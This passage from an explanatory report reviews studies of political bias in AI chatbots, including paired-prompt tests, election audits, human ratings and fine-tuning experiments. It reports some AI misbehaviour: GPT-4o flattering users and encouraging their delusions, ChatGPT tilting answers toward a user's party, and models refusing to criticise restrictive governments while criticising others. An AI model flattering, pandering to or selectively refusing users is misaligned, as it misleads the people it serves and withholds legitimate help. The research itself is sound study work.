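A month later, Anthropic published the results of its paired prompts, along with the prompts and the grading instructions. The 1,350 pairs include requests for arguments, persuasive essays, stories and jokes, as well as questions about evidence and about what the model would support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures:

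- even-handedness: whether both requests received help of similar depth, quality and evidence
- opposing perspectives: whether a reply acknowledged the other side, for example with a sentence beginning "however"
- refusals: whether the model declined to help

One of Anthropic's pairs concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Suppose a model is asked to write a persuasive essay in favor of each party's approach. For the Democrats, it writes three detailed paragraphs with figures on insurance coverage. For the Republicans, it writes five bullet points without evidence and adds that, according to critics, more people would go uninsured. The model does well on refusals because it answered both requests. Only the Republican reply earns credit for mentioning an opposing view. The pair fails on even-handedness because the Democrats received a stronger case.

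| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic treats the top four models as equally even-handed, which is reasonable because only three points separate them. GPT-5's lower score is harder to interpret because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt, while Claude, Grok and Llama ran with theirs. Claude's prompt includes instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

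A high score for opposing perspectives is not always desirable either. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want a rebuttal in it, and OpenAI does not count one-sided coverage as bias when the user has requested it. The two companies' tests could therefore rank the same pair of essays differently.

Newer Claude models have almost reached the top of the scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came mainly from requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. On 1,350 pairs, the even-handedness scores correspond to about 23 failures for Mythos 5.1 and 69 for Mythos 5. With so few failures left, the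 test can no longer distinguish well between the best models. These figures are not directly comparable with those of November 2025, because Anthropic has since updated the test and the earlier Claude models had a system prompt.

### The language of Congress

Independent researchers have used tests that do not depend on a developer's idea of good behaviour. Rozado had 20 chatbots write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, then compared the texts with 1,000 phrases typical of each party in Congress. All 20 wrote more like Democrats than like Republicans.

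Rozado included two models that developers had deliberately trained on politically skewed text. The left-wing one used far more Democratic phrases, but the right-wing one used only slightly more Republican phrases. The right-wing model's training may have been milder, but the result also fits Rozado's suspicion that Democratic phrases are more common in everyday English, which would make the measure score neutral text as left-leaning.

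Two other measures in the study do not depend on vocabulary. GPT-4o mini classified the chatbots' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and the results were mostly left-leaning for every chatbot. It also rated the chatbots' tone towards 290 politicians, judges and journalists, which was usually warmer towards those left of centre. The tone results are weaker evidence, since a text may be negative about a politician because of a scandal rather than party.

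In Rozado's combined ranking, the least biased chatbots were Gemma 1.1 2b, a small model from Google, and an early version of Grok, though both still leaned moderately left. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the most biased. All of these models are now several generations old.

### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

IssueBench builds realistic requests more systematically, using 3,916 writing templates that Röttger and other researchers derived from people's actual requests to chatbots. Each template has a gap for the subject, as in "Write a report on X". A tester puts the same issue into many templates, has a grader classify each text the model writes as for, against or neutral, and looks at the balance. One essay may be one-sided by chance or because of its genre, but a tendency that recurs in reports, speeches and social media posts probably comes from the model.

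Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, applied the method to Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election. They took 97 policy proposals from three voting advice applications, added ten of their own, and put each of the 107 into 77 templates translated into Swedish. They wrote each request in three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea, and one calling it a bad idea. Six models produced 148,302 responses in July and August 2026.

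The models followed 83% to 93% of requests to argue for a proposal and 97% to 99% of requests to argue against one. They differed more when the request was neutral. Most of GPT's texts were neutral or balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok's texts were mostly balanced on only nine proposals and entirely supportive on 50. Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral were in between. No model wrote mainly against any proposal.

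That last result suggests that the requests meant to be neutral were not quite neutral. Bruinsma and colleagues' example asks for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", so a model that argues for the euro has done what the user wanted. The scores on gender law suggest the same. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. These proposals are politically opposed, so the models seem to have supported whatever the request put forward.

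Grok's scores on gender do have a political direction. On the third legal gender, it produced 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. (Three more were refusals, which do not count.) Its position is therefore:

(11 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 25 × 0 − 17 × 1 − 20 × 2) ÷ 74 = −0.46

Grok scored +1.92 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. It was also more supportive than the other models of deporting dual citizens (+1.55 against +0.68) and banning burqas in public (+1.36 against +0.54). The largest gap was on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, where Grok scored +1.22 and the others averaged −0.03. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links this pattern to Elon Musk's stated wish for Grok to be closer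 to his own views.

Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the models with the eight parties in parliament by averaging the distance between each model's and each party's positions on 97 proposals. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, although the centre-right Moderates were almost as close to Grok. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

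A model may be nearest to the Social Democrats without agreeing with them politically. The parties' positions could be −2, −1, +1 or +2, but not 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on everything, so the party nearest to it would be the one that gave the fewest "completely agree" and "completely disagree" answers. A model that wrote in favour of every proposal, left-wing or right-wing, could also end up in the middle. The study is good evidence that Grok differs from the others on migration, crime and gender, but weaker evidence that the others are neutral.

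### Languages, wars and leaders

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) used the same templates to study bias for and against countries. They chose 30 issues about the United States and 30 about China from more than 13,000 news articles, and wrote every request in English and Chinese. Two American and two Chinese models, all now superseded, each answered 36,000 requests.

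| Model | China issues: entirely favourable texts, English → Chinese | US issues: mostly or entirely critical texts, English → Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.0% → 22.1% | 10.5% → 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% → 16.7% | 17.8% → 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% → 30.2% | 19.2% → 30.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 6.3% → 29.5% | 19.0% → 30.4% |

All four models wrote more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. In Chinese, the Chinese models also became more critical of the United States, while the American models became slightly less critical. Lim and Röttger measured how much the mix of positions changed when they switched the language and when they switched the models' country of origin. Language had the larger effect overall (0.066 against 0.056, where 0 means no change), especially on China's domestic politics, but origin mattered more on most American issues.

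It is hard to say which language's texts are closer to neutral. A critical text about the treatment of Uyghurs may reflect the evidence rather than a slant. But the facts are the same in both languages, so the difference between the texts shows that something besides the facts influenced at least one version. State-controlled media in the training data are one possible cause.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) kept the facts the same for each country by inventing 61 scenarios of war crimes, aggression and other violations of international law, then swapping the countries' names. For example, Russia's forces attack Ukraine in one version, and Ukraine's forces attack Russia in the same way in the other. Seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) classified the act, rated its severity and defended each side. A grader model compared the replies to the two versions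 on five points, including loaded wording and the assignment of responsibility, and scored their differences from 0 to 15.

Any two long answers differ somewhat, even without bias. The researchers therefore also tested invented countries and pairs without recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than these controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. Anthropic's paired prompts have no such control, so some failures in that test may be ordinary variation between two texts.

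Much of Qwen3.5-122B's gap came from refusals in which it rejected a scenario as untrue or implausible for one country but accepted it for the other. This happened in 22% of the pairs involving conflict or tension. Both Qwen models were especially uneven when China was involved. Abboud and colleagues accept that plausibility may explain part of the difference. An attack by Taiwan on China, for example, is less plausible than the reverse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the best score, partly because it often refused both versions.

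Unequal refusals can also protect rulers from criticism. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, tested whether models would criticise governments around the world. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, the Board asked ten models from six companies, including Meta, for material such as protest flyers and poems, and sorted countries by Freedom House's rankings of political freedom. The Board found that the models refused 14% of requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones.

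In one example from the Associated Press's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude wrote pamphlets criticising Donald Trump and King Charles but declined to write them about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and China's leader, who tolerate less criticism. Claude models score above 90% on Anthropic's own test, but that test concentrates on American politics and would not detect this difference. The refusal rates do not show why the models declined. They may have absorbed those countries' restrictions, or they may have been cautious because a critic there could go to prison.

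### How far to trust a grader

A company that uses its own model as grader invites suspicion. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded itself and its competitors, and it placed Gemini and Grok slightly ahead of itself. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders' scores for the models correlated at 0.86 on even-handedness, 0.76 on opposing perspectives and 0.82 on refusals. OpenAI checked its grader against its own reference answers, which is less likely to reveal a slant that the grader and the answers share.

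The two graders agreed on 92% of individual pairs, more often than people did, but graders will often agree by chance when most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most when grading Llama 4. Anthropic staff read the replies and found that GPT-5 had passed some pairs in which one reply avoided the request, for example by saying only that the issue is complex, and others in which both replies were useful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude gave more weight to equal substance. This is closer to Anthropic's written definition, which requires helpful replies to both requests, but Llama 4's score of 66% still partly reflects how strictly the grader applied that definition.

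Independent studies suggest that rankings are more trustworthy than exact scores. Abboud and colleagues had two models grade every pair. GLM-4.7, from a Chinese developer, found more bias than Claude Opus 4.5, by 1.5 to 2.2 points on the 15-point scale, but the two ranked the seven models almost identically. Hiding the countries' names barely changed Claude's scores, so any bias it has about those countries probably had little effect on its grading.

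Graders also need to be checked against human judgments in each language. Lim and Röttger compared six candidates with human labels for 500 English and Chinese texts. They chose the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.81 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Bruinsma and colleagues used the same grader for Swedish. They have set aside 540 responses for two people to check, but have not finished, so the grader's accuracy in Swedish is unknown.

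### Helping both sides and still preferring one

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of the six models in Anthropic's test, but it was also the model furthest from the centre of the Political Compass in Sakhawat and colleagues' audit. Both results could be correct, because a model can argue either side of an issue well and still strongly favour one side when asked to take a position.

Paired prompts rarely reveal such a preference because the model seldom has to choose. Anthropic's test does include questions about what the model would support, but a model that declines to take a position on either request in a pair has treated them equally. The hidden preference would hardly affect a student who wants a debate speech, but it could affect an official who asks for the three best ways to reduce homelessness, because the model then has to choose some policies over others. Rozado asked models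 for policy recommendations of this kind, and their answers leaned left.

The tests also leave out users' history with a chatbot, since Anthropic's paired prompts and the Swedish requests are all single messages. Real users return to a chatbot over weeks and reveal who they are, and Fu and colleagues found that a user's identity alone can shift an answer. Bastiaan Bruinsma told Chalmers University of Technology that the team had examined the models "in isolation" and next wants to study chatbots that have a history with their users.

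## Ratings by people and audits of chatbots in use

Ratings by people measure how readers judge a chatbot's answers, which questionnaires and grader models do not. In 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University had 10,007 Americans rate the answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. The raters made 180,126 assessments, about 18 each. One question was whether the federal minimum wage should "be significantly increased or remain at its current level" (Shibu, 2025, *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*).

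### What readers from both parties saw

Raters compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer explains that raters picked the more biased answer, or said that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias. The researchers averaged these judgements into a score for each model, where negative numbers meant a slant towards Democrats.

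A simplified example shows how such an average behaves. Suppose each judgement counts as −1 for a Democratic slant, +1 for a Republican slant and 0 for none. If 30 people out of 100 see a Democratic slant, 13 see a Republican slant and 57 see none, the score is:

(13 − 30) ÷ 100 = −0.17

The score is an average, so it doesn't show how far the raters disagreed. It would be the same if 17 people saw a Democratic slant and everyone else saw none.

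OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 in the study, a slant that was modest on average but very consistent. Raters saw a Democratic slant in its answers on 27 of the 30 topics and no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and raters saw a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and none on 21.

Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that raters thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger. The Democrats' ratings are more persuasive because they had no partisan motive to complain of a slant towards their own side. Raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that in Google's, and the second strongest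 in those of Elon Musk's xAI.

Hall and the other researchers repeated the ratings with models released by late summer 2025. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports that Grok then had the most left-leaning score and that Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left lean. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models compared.

When the researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance, raters saw less slant. On the death penalty, an Alibaba model's original answer argued for abolition without mentioning deterrence or victims' families. A Google model given the instruction presented strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Raters trusted neutral answers more and thought they were better. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the instruction reduced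 perceived slant most among Republicans. A developer can therefore change how slanted a model appears by adding a sentence to its instructions, without retraining it.

Hall also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that raters considered unslanted. This suggests that people do not simply reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. But a person who dislikes an answer may call it both slanted and poor, which could by itself explain the link between the two ratings. The neutral instruction is better evidence because the researchers used it to change the answers.

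Ratings like these can show that readers notice a slant and whether they notice it across party lines, but not that an answer is wrong or that a neutral-looking one is fair. Neutral answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", and some readers may have responded to those words more than to the arguments. Comparing answers in pairs may also affect the ratings, since a mild answer could look slanted beside a very careful one and balanced beside a polemic.

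Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose questions whose answers depend on values, so that raters would not mistake an unwelcome fact for bias. Hall told Harrison that on other subjects even a plain statement of facts might seem biased, and that some facts or principles may need to outweigh readers' perceptions.

Hall nevertheless prefers human ratings to the developers' own tests, partly because models often judged slant differently from the raters. Hall also doubts that the public will trust companies that grade themselves. Both are fair objections to OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods, but surveys of 10,000 people are too expensive to repeat for every new model. Hall suggests surveying small groups regularly and training a grader on their ratings, though no model can yet predict those ratings accurately.

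### The Washington Post's test and a rerun

In June 2026 The Washington Post put the same questions to newer models through their APIs, which let software send requests to a model without going through the chatbot product. The models had to answer in at most 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter then marked each answer as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

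The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the other 93%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on transgender rights, but gave left-leaning ones more often. Arya, which is openly conservative, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

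The newspaper asked every question five times, and the shares stayed fairly stable, which is evidence that the test was reliable. Its validity was weaker, because few people ask a chatbot about the electoral college and limit the answer to 30 words.

A rerun posted on the online forum LessWrong tested how much these conditions mattered by asking GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the same questions and removing the restrictions in steps.

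| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the newspaper's instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without a system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Under the last set of conditions, GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81.1% of its answers and Claude did so in all of them.

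The word limit is partly justified because it tests what a model includes when it cannot include everything, and Gemini's answers show that 30 words are enough to present two sides. The test is a reasonable way to compare models under the same limit, but a poor basis for claims about what ChatGPT's users read.

The rest of the system prompt looks harmless, but removing it changed GPT-5.5's answers even more than removing the word limit did. In separate tests of the sentences, an instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to matter most. Essays usually argue for one side, so the word may have led the models to do the same. This is only a plausible guess, because the differences between sentences were within the margin of error.

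Some of the slant that 10,007 Americans saw in the earlier ratings may also have come from the prompt, which implied that the model should write an essay. According to Schaul, the Dartmouth and Stanford researchers used the same prompt as the newspaper, apart from a longer word limit. Nobody has measured how much the wording contributed, and the older models may have reacted to it differently.

Another problem is that some of the questions were fringe. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The newspaper treated "yes" as the right-leaning position, although most Republicans would probably reject it. The rerun kept only the 19 of 30 questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 had given 51 left-only answers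 out of 150, and 36 of those were to the 11 excluded questions.

Leaving out the question on conquest is easy to defend, because a model that presents only the case against conquest is not siding with Democrats. But the 30% threshold is one of many possible, and the rerun adopted it after the newspaper had published its results. Removing every unpopular position also discards useful evidence. A better test would include equally unpopular proposals from the left and check whether the models dismissed them just as firmly.

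Checking whether an answer mentions both sides can also understate its lean. The newspaper's method would record an answer as balanced even if it gave the conservative argument one clause and then recommended the progressive policy. The rerun therefore had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers more strictly. They rated 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers as showing at least some preference for the left, but only 21.1% as failing to give right-leaning arguments serious consideration. They rated 67.4% of the answers as left of centre based on evidence, framing and conclusions together. Most of these leaned moderately, and 10.5% of all answers were solidly left.

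Claude was much closer to balanced. The graders found some preference for the left in 29.5% of its answers, all of which still took right-leaning arguments seriously. Overall, they rated 81.1% of Claude's answers as even-handed, 15.8% as centre-left and none as solidly left.

GPT-5.5's lean shows up in about one answer in six if the scorer looks for missing arguments, and in about two in three if the scorer looks for a preference. The newspaper was right that the model leans left, but it overstated how often ChatGPT leaves out opposing arguments.

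The companies disputed the newspaper's results. Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products and Claude usually has more room for context, and the rerun supports this. Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, but the rerun, which used the published instructions, came close to the newspaper's figure for GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have used ChatGPT instead of the API, and the two could well give different answers.

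### How products differ from the bare model

Most tests of political bias use APIs because they are cheap and allow thousands of requests. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) acknowledges that testing chatbots instead would have been closer to what voters saw. But when the project began, most platforms limited how many questions a researcher could ask, and it was hard to stop past chats from affecting the answers.

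*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven versions of the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots with the matching API models. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent the same questions to each chatbot and its API model within seconds of each other, with memory and, where possible, web search switched off. The nine tests covered general knowledge and reasoning, social bias and sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, a model read a person's account of a moral dispute and then a version with the roles reversed, and lost credit if it sided with the writer both times.

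API models scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than the chatbot products, and their answers were more consistent. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The researchers gave the API models publicly circulated system prompts and varied the settings for randomness and reasoning. This changed some results but did not reliably close the gap. Part of the gap may come from differences in the models themselves, since companies do not reveal exactly which version the product uses.

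The difference between the API and the product can also go in either direction. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the API and half in ChatGPT. Human graders recorded flattery, encouragement of delusions and other harmful behaviour. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much of it through the API as in ChatGPT. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and ChatGPT behaved worse than the API model. When the same API model was tested again two months later, its behaviour had also reversed.

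Neither study measured political slant, but they show that a tester cannot estimate what users of the product see by adding a fixed correction to an API score, because the correction would depend on the model, the behaviour and the date.

In an October 2026 test, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time. The models were not just naming the likely winner, since GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. OpenAI replied that a test through the API does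 not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT in its users' own accounts

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit of ChatGPT through the existing accounts of 160 users. The users were in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, five states with competitive Senate races. The audit ran from October 31 to November 3, the last days before the midterm elections.

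The participants told the researchers about their party, ideology and voting intentions, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT political questions through their own accounts. The questions were about the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two grader models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no information about whether memory had been on.

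By comparing two answers with memory off, the researchers could estimate how much slant varies by chance. The difference between an answer with memory and one without was larger than this by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread.)

Memory also moved ChatGPT's answers towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. This is a little under 0.1 points, equivalent to about one answer in twelve moving by a full point while the others stayed the same. The shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. The graders found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

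These 576 answers differ sharply from Convovo's, in which GPT named a Democrat almost every time. The product's instructions may explain part of the contrast, but so may the questions. The Princeton researchers asked things like "Who should I vote for in the Senate race in Texas?" and did not forbid hedging. ChatGPT seldom named a candidate under those conditions, while Convovo's result shows which candidate the model names when pressed.

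The effect of memory is also far smaller than the shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel produced in questionnaires by having the asker state their party. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT had to infer a user's politics from earlier chats, and many people's chats may contain little about politics. An average across 160 users could hide a much larger shift for the few who discuss politics often. Even with memory off, a chatbot often has access to a user's name and approximate location, so comparing answers with memory on and off may miss some personalisation.

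*AI Pandering* (2026) audits ChatGPT and Grok with language models that play users of different political views, so researchers control what the chatbot learns about each user. The Princeton design uses real accounts, which gives up that control but can show what a chatbot has learned from ordinary use. OpenAI's estimate of bias in real traffic does not compare the answers that different users get to the same question, so it cannot show whether a chatbot tailors its answers to them.

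The Princeton audit compares each person's answers with memory on to their answers with memory off, so it measures how far memory moves ChatGPT, not whether ChatGPT leans without it. The researchers call their analysis preliminary and expect the numbers to change. Their description of the results has already changed. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quoted them on November 10 as saying that answers with memory differed significantly in structure, for example in citing government websites. Eight days later, they reported no substantial difference in sources. The shift towards the user's party is statistically significant only at the 5% threshold and needs confirmation.

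The importance of this shift also depends on how many people ask such questions. The Princeton researchers cite surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked. A single reader might not notice a shift of this size, but it would reach millions of people.

### Partisan websites among the cited sources

Answers about a current election depend heavily on web search, because a model's training ends long before polling day, and models differ greatly in the pages they choose. For 18 days before the midterms, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models the same open question about each of the 35 Senate races and collected more than 15,750 answers. Two models answering the same question on the same day usually shared fewer than a tenth of their sources. About a quarter of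 GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude hardly ever cited either kind, and more than half of its citations were to news. It looked up polls for 30% of its answers but the candidates' positions for just 6%. The choice between GPT and Claude would therefore affect whether a user read more of what candidates wrote about themselves or more about who was ahead.

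Chatbots sometimes cite partisan publications designed to look like local newspapers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an analysis of these sites in Politico Magazine in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 election answers that NewsGuard analyzed from seven chatbots cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The analysis, quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), says voters receive partisan talking points "in the guise of neutral news summaries".

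NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that readers need them. Its percentage also counts citations rather than slanted answers, and a chatbot might cite a partisan site only for the date of a debate. The missing labels are a fault whether or not the answer is slanted, because readers have no reason to be careful with what appears to be a local newspaper.

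A test by the American broadcaster NPR shows how websites posing as local news can affect a chatbot's answers. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that websites of unknown origin were promoting Democrats in important House races. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan". Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote one Democrat, and that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected.

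A model can produce an answer like that without any political lean of its own if it treats the amount of published detail as a sign of a candidate's commitment. Whoever publishes the most about a candidate can then influence the ranking. Conservative material can enter answers in the same way. In Convovo's test, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. In Miyazaki and Thompson's study, however, Grok relied on The New York Times more than on any other news outlet. Convovo required Grok to choose a candidate, which may have changed what it searched for.

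Foreign state media raise a related concern, although NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that AI answers mostly cited state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. ChatGPT promoted the sites that support Democrats, but Google's products avoided doing so, which shows that a company can keep at least some of these pages out of its answers without changing the model.

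## Experiments that change a model's slant

A test can show that a model leans politically, but finding out why requires changing the model and comparing its answers before and after. Researchers and developers have changed the training text, added small sets of example answers, rewritten the system prompt, and altered the numbers a model computes as it writes.

### The text that models learn from

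Changing the pretraining text would be the most direct experiment, but training a large model from scratch is very expensive. Ceron and colleagues instead measured the political leaning of the text that existing models were trained on. They chose three model families whose developers publish their training data, and took between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each collection. Two language models classified every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

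| Collection | Stage of training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (for Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (for Olmo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (for Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (for Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3's example conversations | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
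| Olmo 3's preference data | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Most documents had no clear lean, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, most of all in the post-training data. When the researchers compared the classifiers' output with human labels, they found that the classifiers had missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

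Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions expressed in the documents with the models' positions on eight policy issues. The average correlation was 0.88. For Olmo 3, it was already above 0.9 after pretraining and rose only slightly afterwards. This is consistent with models getting their political positions from text but doesn't prove it, because each correlation rests on only eight issues and the pretraining collections are so similar (0.96) that a model's positions would match another model's training text almost as well as its own.

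In 2023 Feng, Park and colleagues provided some of the missing evidence about cause by continuing the pretraining of small models on partisan news and Reddit posts. The models' Political Compass scores generally moved towards the politics of the added text, though usually not far.

### Small sets of examples and how far they spread

Fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a small set of examples, is much cheaper. According to *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Rozado showed in 2024 that a little fine-tuning could move a model to any chosen part of the political spectrum. Later researchers have asked what else such fine-tuning changes.

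Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to the same 200 economics questions. One version's answers favoured free markets, and the other's leaned left. Both sets of answers were dry and factually defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. A grader model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to questions on other subjects from 0 to 1.

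The free-market version moved right by an average of 0.186, and the other moved left by 0.168. The shift extended to questions about criminal justice, the environment, and even holidays and food. Answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. The right-trained models also became more likely to choose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" in questions about physical directions, which suggests that part of the effect is a crude association between words.

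Material that a company might use for ordinary work had similar effects. Fifty answers about hiring and workplace disputes, in the style of a human resources consultant, moved the model left by 0.152. A hundred answers expressing a preference for country music over pop moved it right. A business that adapts a model to its own subject could therefore change the model's politics without intending to.

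The size of the shift depends on the measure. On the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues used, a score of partisan lean fell only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-wing training and rose to 0.07 after left-wing training. Google's Gemma 3 shifted less than GPT-4.1. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the left-trained model's shift and removed most of the right-trained model's.

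Graham and colleagues suspect that the model infers what sort of person would write the examples and then answers as that person. Putting five of the examples in the original model's instructions produced most of the shift on economics but much less of it on other subjects. Fine-tuning seems to change more than the opinions in the examples.

Other experiments also found spillover between topics. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on right-leaning answers about race changed answers about the economy. Freezing the parts of the network that affect many political topics reduced the spillover by only 20%. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training a model to support coastal or southern American sports teams also changed its political answers,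 for no clear reason. Developers can easily change a model's slant, but they cannot yet predict all the side effects.

### System prompts and the changes to Grok

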